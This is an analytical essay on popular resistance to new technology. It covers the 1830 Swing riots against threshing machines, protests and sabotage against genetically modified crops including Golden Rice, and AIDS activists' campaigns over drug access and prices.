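Many people who weren't workers sympathized with the wreckers. Hobsbawm writes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, though plenty of small masters must have known who they were. Small producers couldn't afford the machines that strengthened their largest competitors, so some of them took the workers' side. The same was true on farms. According to Griffin, a farmer named Goose bribed laborers to break a threshing machine during riots in East Anglia in 1822.

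### The Swing riots

Before machines, farm laborers threshed grain by hand, beating it loose from its husks with a flail. They did this through the winter, when there was little other work, and it could provide up to half their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Farmers needed less labor for the same grain, and often had women and boys feed the machine in place of men.

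On August 24, 1830, a gang of about two dozen men broke a threshing machine in the Elham Valley in Kent. They had warned local farmers first, and they spared those who stopped using their machines. Over the next month the gang grew and broke machines across a wider area. When the first of them came to trial, a nervous court gave them four days in jail, although the maximum sentence was seven years' transportation. By November there were riots across the south of England. Farmers received threatening letters signed "Swing", an imaginary captain like General Ludd, and had their barns and haystacks set on fire.

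Crowds broke machines and also demanded higher wages, more generous poor relief (parish welfare) and lower tithes (the church tax on farm produce). In the wooded parts of Hampshire, where few farmers had threshing machines, they pulled down workhouses instead. Some farmers put their machines out in the open for the crowd to break. There were about 3,000 incidents in all, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The courts heard 1,976 cases, and 19 people were hanged and 505 transported. The unrest also helped to bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more people the vote.

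### Did threshing machines cause the riots?

Historians had blamed the riots on the machines, the poor laws, the weather, the loss of common land and the example of revolution in France. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the effect of the machines. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, usually because a farm that had one was for sale or rent. They added machines listed in official surveys of farming and matched both sets to records of riots in 9,674 parishes of England and Wales. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent in those without.

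Parishes with machines may have differed in other ways, so Caprettini and Voth ran a regression to estimate how riots varied with machines among parishes that were alike in other measured ways: population density, the share of people in farm work, the ratio of men to women, and the distance to Elham and to the nearest town with a newspaper. Each extra machine was associated with 0.39 more riots, or 0.35 when they compared only parishes in the same region. This is a large difference, since the average parish had 0.31 riots.

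The link between machines and riots could still be misleading. Farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would make machines look less provocative than they were. Something unmeasured, such as a harsh local landlord, might have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter 55 percent as much as the measured ones to explain away the whole result. They consider that reassuringly high, but economists who use this test commonly look for 100 percent.

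Soil type offers a better way to test whether threshing machines caused riots. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and heavy clay soils in Britain were bad for wheat. Parishes on lighter soil therefore grew more wheat and bought more machines, for reasons unrelated to how angry the laborers were. Economists call such a factor an instrument. It works somewhat like assigning machines by lottery, provided that soil affects riots only through the machines.

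A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. If the difference in machines accounts for the whole difference in riots, each machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 ÷ 0.034). Comparing parishes within regions gives 6.6.

Caprettini and Voth checked whether parishes with light and heavy soil differed in other ways that could explain the riots. Both kinds of parish spent similar amounts on poor relief, had similar shares of farm workers and grew similar amounts of grain overall. They had also been about equally peaceful before 1830, and the gap in riots appeared only afterwards. These checks make it hard to argue that light soil attracted rebellious people, but they can't rule out that the bad harvest of 1830 affected wheat districts differently. The method is sensitive to that kind of problem because soil had so little effect on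 the number of recorded machines. If light soil led to even 0.034 extra riots per parish in some other way, the estimate would rise by one riot per machine.

### Why the two estimates are so far apart

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is 16 times the simple estimate of 0.39. Most of the gap probably comes from machines missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements.

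If the records included one machine in nine at random, and machines were scattered independently across parishes, the unrecorded machines would be spread evenly over parishes with and without a recorded one. A parish with one recorded machine would then have about one more machine than a parish with none, and the simple estimate would be roughly right. But if light soil brought nine extra machines to a district, the records would show only about one of them, and the soil method would attribute the riots caused by all nine to that one machine.

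On these assumptions, the soil estimate should be about nine times the simple one, or 3.5 riots per recorded machine. The actual soil estimate, 6.4, is about twice that. If farmers avoided machines in restless parishes, the simple estimate would be too low, which would explain some of the gap. Riots also spread between neighboring parishes, which tend to share the same soil, so some riots in light-soil parishes may have begun over machines next door. Chance could account for the rest, because the margin of error around 6.4 runs from about 3.2 to 9.5.

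The estimate of 6.4 riots per recorded machine also implies more riots than took place. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so machines alone would have caused 0.40 riots per parish, but there were only 0.31 from all causes. Dividing 6.4 by nine gives about 0.7 riots for each real machine, and the simple estimate gives about 0.4. That range is rough, but it is more plausible than six riots per machine and still makes threshing machines an important cause.

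### Nearby towns and common land

Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes into two halves by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing towns. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong. They argue that a laborer near a town who lost the winter's threshing could walk there to look for work, and so had less reason to riot. They call looking for work elsewhere "exit" and rioting "voice", terms they borrow from Hirschman, who also described the tunnel effect.

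Laborers had often kept a cow or a few sheep on common land before landowners turned it into private fields, a process called enclosure. Those who lost the commons depended on wages alone. The link between machines and riots was markedly stronger in parishes where this had happened than in those with little enclosure.

Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, mainly because they couldn't check them with the soil method. Once they split the parishes into smaller groups, soil no longer predicted machines well enough, so they had to rely on the simple regression, despite its weaknesses. Of the 15 manufacturing towns listed in the data appendix to a 2019 draft by Caprettini and Voth, 11 were in Lancashire, Cheshire or Yorkshire. Living near one often meant living in the north, where farming and the local history of protest were also different. The explanation about jobs is plausible,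 but the comparison can't separate it from the other differences between the two halves.

### How the riots spread

Most parishes with a threshing machine had no riots, and some without one did, partly because riots spread from parish to parish. Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, studied 9,484 English parishes to see how riots in one affected others within 10 kilometers, about as far as a laborer would usually walk. They estimate that each additional riot with a local cause led on average to 3.15 more elsewhere, as neighbors copied it and their own neighbors copied them.

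Neighboring parishes might also riot together because they have the same problems, which can look like contagion. Aidt and Leon-Ablan dealt with this by predicting the riots next door from conditions there, such as the type of farming and the number of craftsmen, and using only the predicted part. This works if those conditions didn't affect the home parish directly. They found little sign of a direct effect, though conditions next door would obviously affect a laborer who worked for farmers in both parishes.

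Parishes with more craftsmen, traders and professionals, and parishes that had sent more petitions to Parliament, had more riots, but only when there were already riots nearby. Leaders in these parishes seem to have been good at bringing in a riot from the next parish, but unable to start one where people had no strong reason to riot. The link with petitions is a little uncomfortable because petitioning is the lawful alternative to rioting, but it doesn't show that petitioners became rioters. A village that can collect signatures has people who know how to organize, and they can use that skill for petitions or riots.

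Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, found that information about the riots spread through personal and trade networks, not through newspapers or transport routes. They also found that the information that mattered wasn't about repression. This seems to conflict with Griffin's account, in which the four-day sentences at Elham convinced workers elsewhere that the machine-breakers had been in the right. Both could be true if the Elham sentences encouraged the first imitators and later crowds paid little attention to the courts. Aidt and Leon-Ablan's results on repression are mixed. Riots spread more easily into parishes near a police force, but also somewhat more easily into parishes far from an army garrison.

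Because riots spread, a machine could also help cause riots in places without machines, where people may have had quite different complaints. Griffin cites a study of Carlisle, in the far north, where rioters in November 1830 were continuing a local quarrel about policing.

### Did the riots slow the machines down?

Hobsbawm thought that the farm laborers, the weakest group of all, had done best. They soon lost their wage increases, but threshing machines did not return on nearly the same scale. Griffin agrees that in many districts the machines weren't in general use again until the early 1840s, partly because farmers who repaired or replaced them risked arson. Earlier attacks, by Wiltshire cloth workers in 1802, also delayed gig mills and shearing frames there for years, and petitioners in 1816 missed the war years, when the town of Trowbridge had none of these machines.

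How much of the delay came from fear is uncertain. Many farmers had never been keen on the machines. Labor was cheap and plentiful in the south, and a farmer who put laborers out of work in winter paid for part of their poor relief through local taxes. The radical journalist William Cobbett, who had defended machinery in 1816, argued after Swing that threshing machines weren't even profitable. The machines spread faster when farms needed more labor and, from about 1850, when workers left the countryside. Hobsbawm admits he can't separate what the rioters achieved from what reluctant employers wanted anyway.

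Statistical evidence that the riots had a lasting effect on invention is thin. In the abstract of an early version of their paper, first posted in 2017, Caprettini and Voth reported that the adoption of technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in areas that had rioted. The abstract of the published article doesn't include this finding. They may have dropped it for lack of space or some other reason, but a finding missing from the published abstract shouldn't carry much weight. A delay of about ten years in many southern districts does seem well supported.

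Even a delay in the spread of threshing machines helped the laborers who won it. A laborer of 40 who kept his threshing work for ten more winters kept much of the winter income of his remaining working life. But 19 people were hanged, penal transportation split hundreds of families, and farmers took back most of the wage gains.

### Unequal gains or plain hardship?

Threshing machines made villages richer but laborers poorer, with the gains going to landowners and farmers. Caprettini and Voth stress that the unrest followed an economic improvement, whereas most research on income and unrest studies bad news for the whole economy, such as a failed harvest that makes nearly everyone poorer. A theory based only on total output would have predicted less unrest in these parishes.

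The same machine raised the farmer's profit and took away the laborer's winter wages, so hardship and inequality arrived together. This makes it hard to prove that laborers rioted because the gains were unequal. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found more riots in parishes with more valuable property, as one would expect if visible wealth made poverty harder to bear. They also note that laborers in rich parishes may have rioted because their employers could afford to give them something.

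Several facts favor hardship as the explanation. Some farmers in West Sussex had benefited from threshing machines for nearly 40 years before anyone broke them in 1830. The big waves of machine-breaking came in years of slump or high unemployment. The crowds asked for work, wages and relief, not a share of the farmer's profit. Voth, in the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), compares the riots to a wildfire. Somebody will always throw a match, so he wants to explain why the forest was dry. He concludes that welfare systems matter more as technology destroys more jobs. That is reasonable, but he and Caprettini didn't test whether more generous poor relief weakened the effect of machines.

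Workers tolerated machines that enriched their owners as long as they still had work, and resisted when a machine, or a new way of using one, threatened to take it. Hobsbawm notes that printers accepted power presses after 1815 with little trouble and fought only when later typesetting machines threatened their own position. Coal miners, who often rioted over other grievances, didn't resist devices that greatly raised output but left the coal-cutter's job unchanged. When spinning jennies first appeared around Blackburn in the late 1760s, crowds burned them, but the attacks mostly stopped as the growing cotton industry hired the people the machines had displaced. Owners presumably did well in all three cases.

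## Genetically modified crops and who owned the benefits

Many opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops, which carry genes that scientists have altered or added in a laboratory, complained that a few companies owned the seeds and took the benefits while everyone else bore the risks. GM crops put few people out of work, and the European shoppers who refused them in the late 1990s had no wages at stake, unlike the laborers who broke threshing machines.

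### Who gained from the first crops

American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996. Some could survive a weedkiller that farmers sprayed over the whole field. Others, called Bt crops, made an insecticidal protein, originally found in a soil bacterium, that kills certain insects. Both kinds could save a farmer money or work, but a GM soybean didn't taste better, keep longer or contain more vitamins than an ordinary one.

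In a 2000 study, the economists Falck-Zepeda, Traxler and Nelson estimated that Bt cotton created gains of about $240 million in 1996. American farmers got 59 percent. Monsanto, which owned the gene, got 21 percent, and the seed company Delta & Pine Land got 5 percent. American consumers got 9 percent and the rest of the world 6 percent. The consumers' share came to about eight cents per American, spread over a year's purchases of cotton goods, so nobody would have noticed it.

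By these figures, farmers gained more than twice as much as the two companies, which hardly fits the usual meaning of elite capture. The companies' estimated share was larger for weedkiller-tolerant soybeans. In the Philippines, Bt corn seed costs roughly twice as much as ordinary hybrid seed but raised productivity by 30 percent on average, according to a speaker quoted in ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). ISAAA promotes biotech crops, so its events are likely to feature good news. But Filipino farmers have expanded GM corn from about 11,000 hectares to 741,000 in just over two decades, which they would be unlikely to do if it lost them money.

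Farmers could profit from genetically modified seed and still resent the terms. Monsanto's customers had to sign contracts promising not to save part of the harvest for sowing, a practice thousands of years old. The company also held patents, so it could sue people who had never signed. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Monsanto against Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer who had bought cheap soybeans from a grain elevator, planted them and saved seed from the crop. Monsanto argued that it could never recover its research costs if one bag of seed could supply a farm forever. That is a serious argument, but farmers who switch to the seed give up some independence under these terms.

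GM crops can also harm farmers who never buy the seed. In August 2026, during a public consultation, 61 Malaysian organizations formally objected to a trial of weedkiller-tolerant rice. They feared that pollen would carry altered genes into other farmers' rice, and said the law offered too little compensation if that happened (Ng, 2026, *Malaysian farmers, environmental groups call for rejection of GMO rice trial*). A farmer who sells to buyers of non-GM rice could then lose those sales without having chosen to grow GM rice.

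### The seeds that would not grow

In March 1998 Delta & Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture received a patent on a way to make a crop's seeds sterile. Farmers could eat or sell the harvest, but it wouldn't sprout if they planted it. Opponents named the method "Terminator". Monsanto's contracts already banned farmers from replanting harvested seed, but the company had to enforce them in court. Sterile seeds would have prevented replanting even in countries where suing millions of small farmers was impossible. Monsanto announced plans that spring to merge with Delta & Pine Land.

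Defenders of sterile seeds pointed out that farmers who grow hybrid corn already buy new seed every year, because saved hybrid seed gives a poorer crop. Sterile seeds might also have kept altered genes from spreading. But saved hybrid seed still produces some harvest. Halweil, in *Monsanto drops the terminator*, cites an estimate that 80 percent of farmers in Africa, Asia and Latin America depended on saved seed, and for many of them a field that didn't sprout could have meant hunger.

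The most effective critic, Gordon Conway, supported biotechnology. He ran the Rockefeller Foundation, which had trained some 400 scientists from developing countries in biotechnology and helped pay for Golden Rice, a vitamin-enriched variety. *Genetically Modified Crops* records that his advice to Monsanto's board in June 1999 included labeling GM food, giving up sterile seeds, and replacing patents in developing countries with a milder form of legal protection.

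Monsanto took the advice on sterile seeds. In *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President* (1999), dated October 4, Shapiro publicly committed the company not to sell them, but he promised nothing about labels or patents. He added that Monsanto held patents on other methods, including one that would switch off only the added trait and leave the seed able to grow, and that it did "not rule out their future development and use". ETC Group, which had campaigned against the technology, welcomed the retreat in *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) but warned that work on related technologies would continue.

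Monsanto gave up little by renouncing sterile seeds. Shapiro said the company didn't yet own the technology, which was at least five years from market and might never work. Graham adds in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle* that the dispute was hurting Monsanto's image and share price and might have scared off foreign companies interested in a deal. Shapiro's letter wasn't legally binding, so it was not a credible commitment in the strict sense of a promise that Monsanto could not profitably break later. But because he made the promise publicly, campaigners could hold the company to it. In 2003 they protested when a Monsanto employee co-wrote an industry paper in favor of the technology, according to GMWatch's *Monsanto promotes terminator seed technology*.

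Monsanto's first attempt to merge with Delta & Pine Land fell through, but it bought the company in 2007. Neither Monsanto nor any other company has sold sterile seeds. Monsanto's pledge not to sell them may be only part of the reason. In 2000 the countries in the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity recommended against field-testing or selling such seeds, and companies might have abandoned them anyway because few buyers wanted them. The wider conflict over genetically modified crops continued, and most of the documented attacks on European trials came after Monsanto made its pledge.

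### Burned fields and uprooted trials

Most opposition to GM crops was lawful. Shoppers avoided them, supermarkets took them off the shelves, and farmers' groups petitioned and sued. But sabotage was unusually common for a modern technology, and some activists committed it in daylight and under their own names.

In November 1998 members of a farmers' movement in the Indian state of Karnataka began burning trial plots of Bt cotton in a campaign called "Operation Cremate Monsanto". Some wrongly believed that the cotton carried sterility genes. Other Indian farmers wanted Bt cotton so much that they grew an unlicensed version before the government approved the crop in 2002. The argument moved to the price of the seed, and in 2006 Andhra Pradesh forced sellers to cut it by more than half. By 2017 GM varieties had a 93 percent share of Indian cotton, according to *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory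 framework for plant genome editing*. The movement had spoken for some farmers but clearly not for most cotton growers.

In France the Confédération Paysanne, a small farmers' union, gave the government until August 12, 2001, to stop all field trials and said it would otherwise call for their destruction. That summer activists destroyed maize belonging to Biogemma, a French company. In Farmers Weekly's *Another French GM trial site attacked*, Biogemma accused the activists of attacking independent French seed companies while "hiding behind the alibi of fighting the big multinationals". Activists could find the sites more easily because the government had just been required to disclose which districts held trials. Secrecy would have made sabotage harder, but it would also have denied neighbors the chance to object.

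Times Higher Education's *French researchers call for an end to GM crop sabotage* reported that 19 French trials were disrupted in a single summer. A list by the French scientist Marcel Kuntz, described in ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010), contains more than 70 acts of vandalism against university or government research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland. Most of the damaged trials were testing safety. At Leeds, vandals destroyed some 400 potato plants in a small legal trial, as its leader recounted in *Vandalism of GM crop puts British academic freedom under threat* (Atkinson, 2008). Kuntz's list shows that public ownership offered little protection, but not whether saboteurs preferred public trials, because he left out company ones. Perhaps the attackers thought companies would eventually profit from the research, or perhaps university plots were easier to reach.

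A few attacks went beyond sabotage. In July 2011 masked attackers overpowered guards at two German trials funded by the federal research ministry, according to Farming Monthly's *Field trials with GM potatoes and wheat destroyed*. On December 31, 1999, members of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental network, set fire to a building at Michigan State University because of a project there that promoted GM crops in poor countries with money from the US government and Monsanto. Nobody was hurt, but the fire did about $1 million in damage, and one of the arsonists was later sentenced to nearly 22 years. The arsonists said they opposed forcing the crops on poor countries, so exclusion and corporate control were part of their stated reasons, but farmers in those countries had no say in the attack.

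A research institute at Colmar, in the French wine region of Alsace, tried to avoid sabotage by letting a group of local people, including opponents of GM crops, help guide a trial of vines with virus-resistant rootstocks. In August 2010, 65 activists, only one of them a winegrower, uprooted the vines. *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond* (2010), the project's own account, concludes that a small part of the public will always refuse to talk, but acknowledges that the destruction may have been a demand to be heard in some other way. The group's members had no authority over activists from elsewhere. This failure doesn't show that the method is useless, because nobody knows how many people would have come to destroy the vines without it.

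Scientists applied for far fewer European trials as the conflict went on. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* counts 1,687 applications from 1991 to 2001 and 868 from 2002 to 2018, a drop from more than 150 a year to about 50. Vandalism probably contributed, but the European Union also tightened its rules in 2001, and few companies want to test a crop they can't expect to sell. Sabotage also destroyed information that opponents could have used. In 2012 campaigners threatened to "decontaminate" a publicly funded English trial of wheat designed to repel aphids. *How to eat an idea*, a researcher's account, describes how disturbing the threat was. The trial went ahead and showed that the wheat did not repel aphids in the field.

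### Was elite capture the reason?

The same companies sold the same crops on much the same terms in the United States, where people ate them for years with little protest. By 2017, farmers there grew GM varieties on about 94 percent of soybean, corn and canola land. Packages carried no GM labels and many Americans didn't know they were eating GM food, so the lack of protest didn't quite mean consent. Still, unequal gains can't fully explain the European revolt if the gains were divided similarly in the United States, where there was no revolt.

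British ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that mad cow disease had probably passed to people and killed some of them. American GM soybeans, mixed with ordinary ones, reached Europe that autumn. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* lists mad cow disease among several scares that damaged confidence in food, and the timing is consistent with the disease having made Europeans warier of GM crops. After a mistake on that scale, it was reasonable to distrust official assurances, even if the ones about GM food were better founded.

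British sales of GM tomato purée suggest that distrust only partly explains the opposition to GM food. The supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling the purée in February 1996, in cans clearly labelled as made from genetically modified tomatoes. Buyers got about a fifth more purée for the same price. They bought roughly 1.8 million cans, and in some shops the GM purée outsold ordinary purée, even after the government announced in March 1996 that BSE in cattle had probably caused a fatal disease in people. Sales collapsed in late 1998, after the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. Other scientists found serious flaws in his study, but the purée was off the shelves by 1999.

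The purée came from Zeneca, a large multinational, so shoppers can't have been boycotting corporate profit as such. They could see that it was cheaper, and the label let them refuse it. This is only one cheap product, and some buyers may never have read the label. But the later collapse in sales is also hard to blame on ownership, which hadn't changed.

George Gaskell and colleagues made a similar argument in 2004, using a large European survey to test whether people rejected GM food because they saw no benefit in it. Officials had assumed that people misunderstood the risks and needed a better explanation of them. Some respondents seemed to weigh risks against benefits. Others seemed to reject the food if they saw no benefit, and their view of the risk made little difference. Telling these people that the risk is one in a billion rather than one in a million won't persuade them, because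 they have no reason to accept either risk.

Surveys like this can't fully separate cause from effect, since people who already dislike a technology tend to deny that it has benefits. Gaskell's findings also support the complaint "there is nothing in it for me" much better than the stronger complaint "a few powerful people are taking everything".

The history of GM medicines also fits this pattern. Since 1982 diabetics have injected human insulin made by GM bacteria, with little public protest, and European surveys have repeatedly found more support for medical uses of genetic modification than for GM food. Companies profit from the insulin, but patients clearly benefit too. The bacteria also grow in steel tanks and don't spread pollen, so the lower environmental risk may also explain the acceptance. In 2005 French activists destroyed fields of GM maize meant to produce medicines, including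 a possible treatment for cystic fibrosis. GMWatch's *Four pharm crop trials trashed in France* reprints the government's condemnation but argues that growing such maize in the open was itself the crime. For these opponents, a medical purpose didn't justify the risk to food crops.

Some people reject GM food because it seems unnatural, even when it would benefit them. In a 2016 American survey by Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 45 percent of respondents opposed GM food and said it should be prohibited no matter how large the benefits or small the risks. Such answers don't always predict behavior, as the purée suggests, but they point to a group that neither cheaper food nor fairer licenses would win over.

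Trade is the most cynical explanation. Europe approved almost no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004, which also protected its farmers from American corn, and the United States, Canada and Argentina won a case against the delay at the World Trade Organization in 2006. But Europe kept importing large quantities of GM animal feed. Kershen (2025), in *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts*, notes that European livestock farmers couldn't meet demand without it. This arrangement suits European farmers, who get cheap feed and less competition, and shoppers, who never see "GM" on meat. Trade interests probably helped keep the rules strict once the public had turned against the crops, but they don't explain why the public turned against them.

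On this evidence, shoppers saw no benefit in GM food, so few defended it, and distrust made its risks seem more real. Ownership mattered most to organized opponents, particularly farmers' groups, whose members were bound by the seed contracts.

### Golden Rice

If people objected mainly to who owned the crops, giving a crop away should remove most of their objection. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer engineered Golden Rice to produce beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Children who get too little vitamin A can go blind or die. In the Philippines, the deficiency affects about 2 million children under five, or 15.5 percent of that age group, according to *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* (Zagado, Romero and colleagues, 2026).

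The inventors arranged licenses that let poor farmers in developing countries use the technology at no extra charge, save seed, and do anything with the crop except export it. Public institutes bred the Philippine variety. The benefit goes to poor children, and Zagado and colleagues estimate that a cup of the cooked rice supplies 30 to 50 percent of a young child's average requirement.

Opposition continued anyway. In August 2013, about 400 protesters entered a trial site in the Bicol region of the Philippines and destroyed the plants. In a 2016 appeal described in *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, 133 Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to end its campaign against GM crops, especially Golden Rice, but Greenpeace continued it.

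Opponents raise several objections that a free license doesn't resolve. SEARICE (2024), a Southeast Asian farmers' advocacy group, argues that the promised vitamins are not worth the possible environmental harm. MASIPAG, a Philippine network of farmers and scientists, says that malnutrition comes from poverty, low wages and high prices, and that better incomes and varied crops would address all forms of malnutrition at once. MASIPAG repeated this argument in 2026 against a GM rice with extra iron and zinc. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), a MASIPAG officer warned that corporate-owned GM crops would replace traditional seeds and trap small farmers in debt.

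PhilRice, the Philippine government's rice institute, owns that rice, not a corporation, according to ISAAA's *Philippines Approves Commercial Propagation of High Iron and Zinc Rice* (2026). The warning makes more sense as a prediction that once a donated crop gets regulators and farmers used to GM rice, a company can follow with one that farmers must pay for. This fear is hard to disprove, because opponents can read a high price as exploitation and a free crop as bait. But it isn't absurd, since the trial that Malaysian groups opposed in 2026 was for a company's weedkiller-tolerant rice.

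The developers also gave people reasons to distrust them. In 2012 it emerged that researchers had fed Golden Rice to Chinese schoolchildren without clearly telling their parents that it was genetically modified. Technical problems caused part of the long delay, which supporters often blame entirely on activists. The first version contained too little beta carotene to be much use, and a later one yielded poorly, so breeders had to start again with another version.

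In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial growing of Golden Rice. Zagado and colleagues describe a pilot that expanded from 38 hectares in 2022 to 117 in late 2023. Farmers said the rice cost about as much to grow as ordinary rice, but their testimony comes from the project's own newsletter, and only willing farmers took part.

MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2022 for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court issued the writ in April 2023, and the case went to the Court of Appeals. The Inquirer reported that the appeals court revoked the permits for Golden Rice and Bt eggplant, an insect-resistant crop, on April 17, 2024, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about their effects.

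No new crop could meet that standard if courts applied it literally. The country's science academy argued that the delay itself did harm, and regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had found the rice as safe as ordinary rice. But the court was concerned with whether the government had done enough to show that the crops were safe, and people who would have to live with a mistake can fairly ask for that. In August 2024 the court confined the ban to the two crops. PhilRice appealed, and Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (December 2025) reported that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force.

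In spring 2026, regulators approved the iron-and-zinc rice for growing, so the courts have not blocked all GM rice. The Philippines also legally grows 741,000 hectares of GM corn, much of it from company seed. Golden Rice had the most generous license of the three, yet it was the one banned. Ownership therefore does not seem to decide which crops opponents stop. It may matter more that rice is the staple food, while most of the corn feeds animals.

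In autumn 2026, two supporters of the technology, ISAAA and the seed and pesticide industry group CropLife Philippines, also held a two-day event and seed plant visit for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. Judges need to understand the science they rule on, but if the industry teaches them, its opponents will reasonably wonder whether other groups get the same access. They may then suspect elite capture even when the crop is free.

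### Patents on gene-edited plants

Gene editing makes it easier to see which objections are about ownership. Tools such as CRISPR can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species, and the result may be identical to a natural mutation. In 2018 the European Union's top court ruled that such plants fall under the strict GM law. In 2023 the European Commission proposed exempting those that conventional breeding could also have produced. Arguments about foreign genes are much weaker for these plants, and patents have become a central issue in the debate.

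European breeders have long relied on a system that lets anyone use a competitor's protected variety to breed a new one. But a patent on a trait can block the sale of the new variety unless the breeder gets a license. Suppose a small company crosses two lettuces and gets one that resists mildew. If a larger company holds a patent on an edit that produces the same resistance, the small company may have to prove that its lettuce acquired the trait naturally, and it may not be able to afford the case even if it would win.

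Large seed companies argue that without patents they would have little reason to pay for the research, and that they already offer licenses through shared platforms. The European Parliament sided with small breeders in February 2024 and voted to ban patents on all plants made with the new techniques. National governments preferred to keep the patents and make them easier to find. The provisional deal negotiators reached in December 2025 followed the governments' approach. It requires companies to disclose their patents in a public database when they register an exempted plant, and the Commission to study how patents affect breeders and farmers. The database would help small breeders find out about patents, but it would not help them pay for licenses.

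Other objections remain, and sabotage continues. In November 2026, GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid* reported that a court had found England's rules on gene-edited plants unlawful in a dispute over labeling and traceability, and that the government still declined to require labels. Öko-Progressives Netzwerk's *Vandalism and destruction of agricultural research* describes how vandals destroyed the University of Milan's trial of risotto rice and the University of Verona's trial of grapevines. Public researchers had edited both crops to resist disease.

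## When people want a technology they cannot get

Unlike opponents of GM crops, who mostly wanted companies to keep a product away from them, people with AIDS in the late 1980s wanted companies and regulators to release more drugs, faster and at lower prices. Many of them were dying, and they blocked traffic, occupied offices and went to court, but they almost never hurt anyone.

### The price of AZT

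In March 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT, the first drug against AIDS. Its maker, Burroughs Wellcome, charged more than $10,000 per patient per year, which made it the most expensive drug ever, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. A week later, 250 members of a new group called ACT UP (AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) protested on Wall Street. They sat down in the road, and police arrested 17. Several weeks later, the FDA announced that it would speed up other AIDS drugs. Many groups credited ACT UP, though the agency had already approved AZT in two years instead of the usual eight to ten.

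ACT UP's first demands included the immediate release of eight experimental drugs and an end to trials that gave a new drug to only some of the patients. Someone with a year to live had good reason to ask for this. But only one of the eight drugs, ddC, was ever approved to treat HIV, so releasing them all immediately would mostly have given people medicines that didn't work.

The activists soon learned a lot about drug testing. In July 1987 they held a four-day vigil at a New York hospital whose AIDS trial unit had only 31 patients. A congressman investigated, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the federal institute in charge, admitted that such units weren't working, partly because they lacked staff. In 1989 ACT UP published its own principles for clinical trials in *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*. The group also proposed a "parallel track", which would give patients early access to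 a new drug while trials continued. Fauci dropped his opposition that June, and 5,000 people soon received a drug called ddI, according to POZ's *All in Good Time*.

The price of AZT took longer to come down. In April 1989 four activists sealed themselves inside an office at Burroughs Wellcome and demanded a cut of at least 25 percent. Peter Staley, one of the four, later estimated in WNYC's *AIDS Activists Take Aim At Gilead To Lower Price Of HIV Drug* that they did $9,000 of property damage. On September 14, seven activists got into the New York Stock Exchange, drowned out the opening of trading with foghorns and unfurled a banner that read "Sell Wellcome". Several days later the company cut the price by 20 percent, to about $6,400. That implies a previous price of about $8,000, so the price had already come down once.

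ACT UP probably hastened the second cut, but the company had other reasons to make it. Weeks before the Stock Exchange protest, the Los Angeles Times article *AIDS Groups Urge Firm to Lower AZT Price* quoted an analyst who predicted a 20 percent cut because a lower price would increase demand. Analysts put the gross margin on AZT, before research, marketing and administration, at about 80 percent, so the company could afford a cut. In an oral history from the Paul Rudolph Institute, a participant in the wider campaign complains that ACT UP took almost all the credit, although other groups had pressed for congressional hearings and newspapers had run critical editorials.

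### South Africa and the generic drugs

From 1996, doctors in rich countries could keep people with HIV alive by combining three drugs. One combination cost about $10,400 a year in the United States in early 2001, according to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Hardly any of the 4.7 million South Africans with HIV could afford that. In 1997 South Africa had passed a law to make medicines cheaper by allowing imports from countries where they cost less, encouraging generics (copies made by other companies) and controlling prices. Thirty-nine drug companies sued to overturn it.

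The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' movement, helped prepare the legal arguments against the companies. Supporters abroad made the case notorious, and 260,000 people signed a petition asking the companies to drop it (MSF 2001). They dropped it on April 19, 2001. In *Victory for Activists, People With HIV/AIDS and Poor People Everywhere!* (2001), the campaign credited public outrage as well as the legal arguments.

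The companies also agreed to pay the government's legal costs. In return, South Africa promised to follow World Trade Organization rules, which it had been offering to do for years, according to California Healthline's *Drug Companies Withdraw Lawsuit Against South Africa*. That November, the organization's members declared at Doha that patent rules should not stop countries from protecting public health. MSF (2002) counted this declaration among the developments the South African case had set off.

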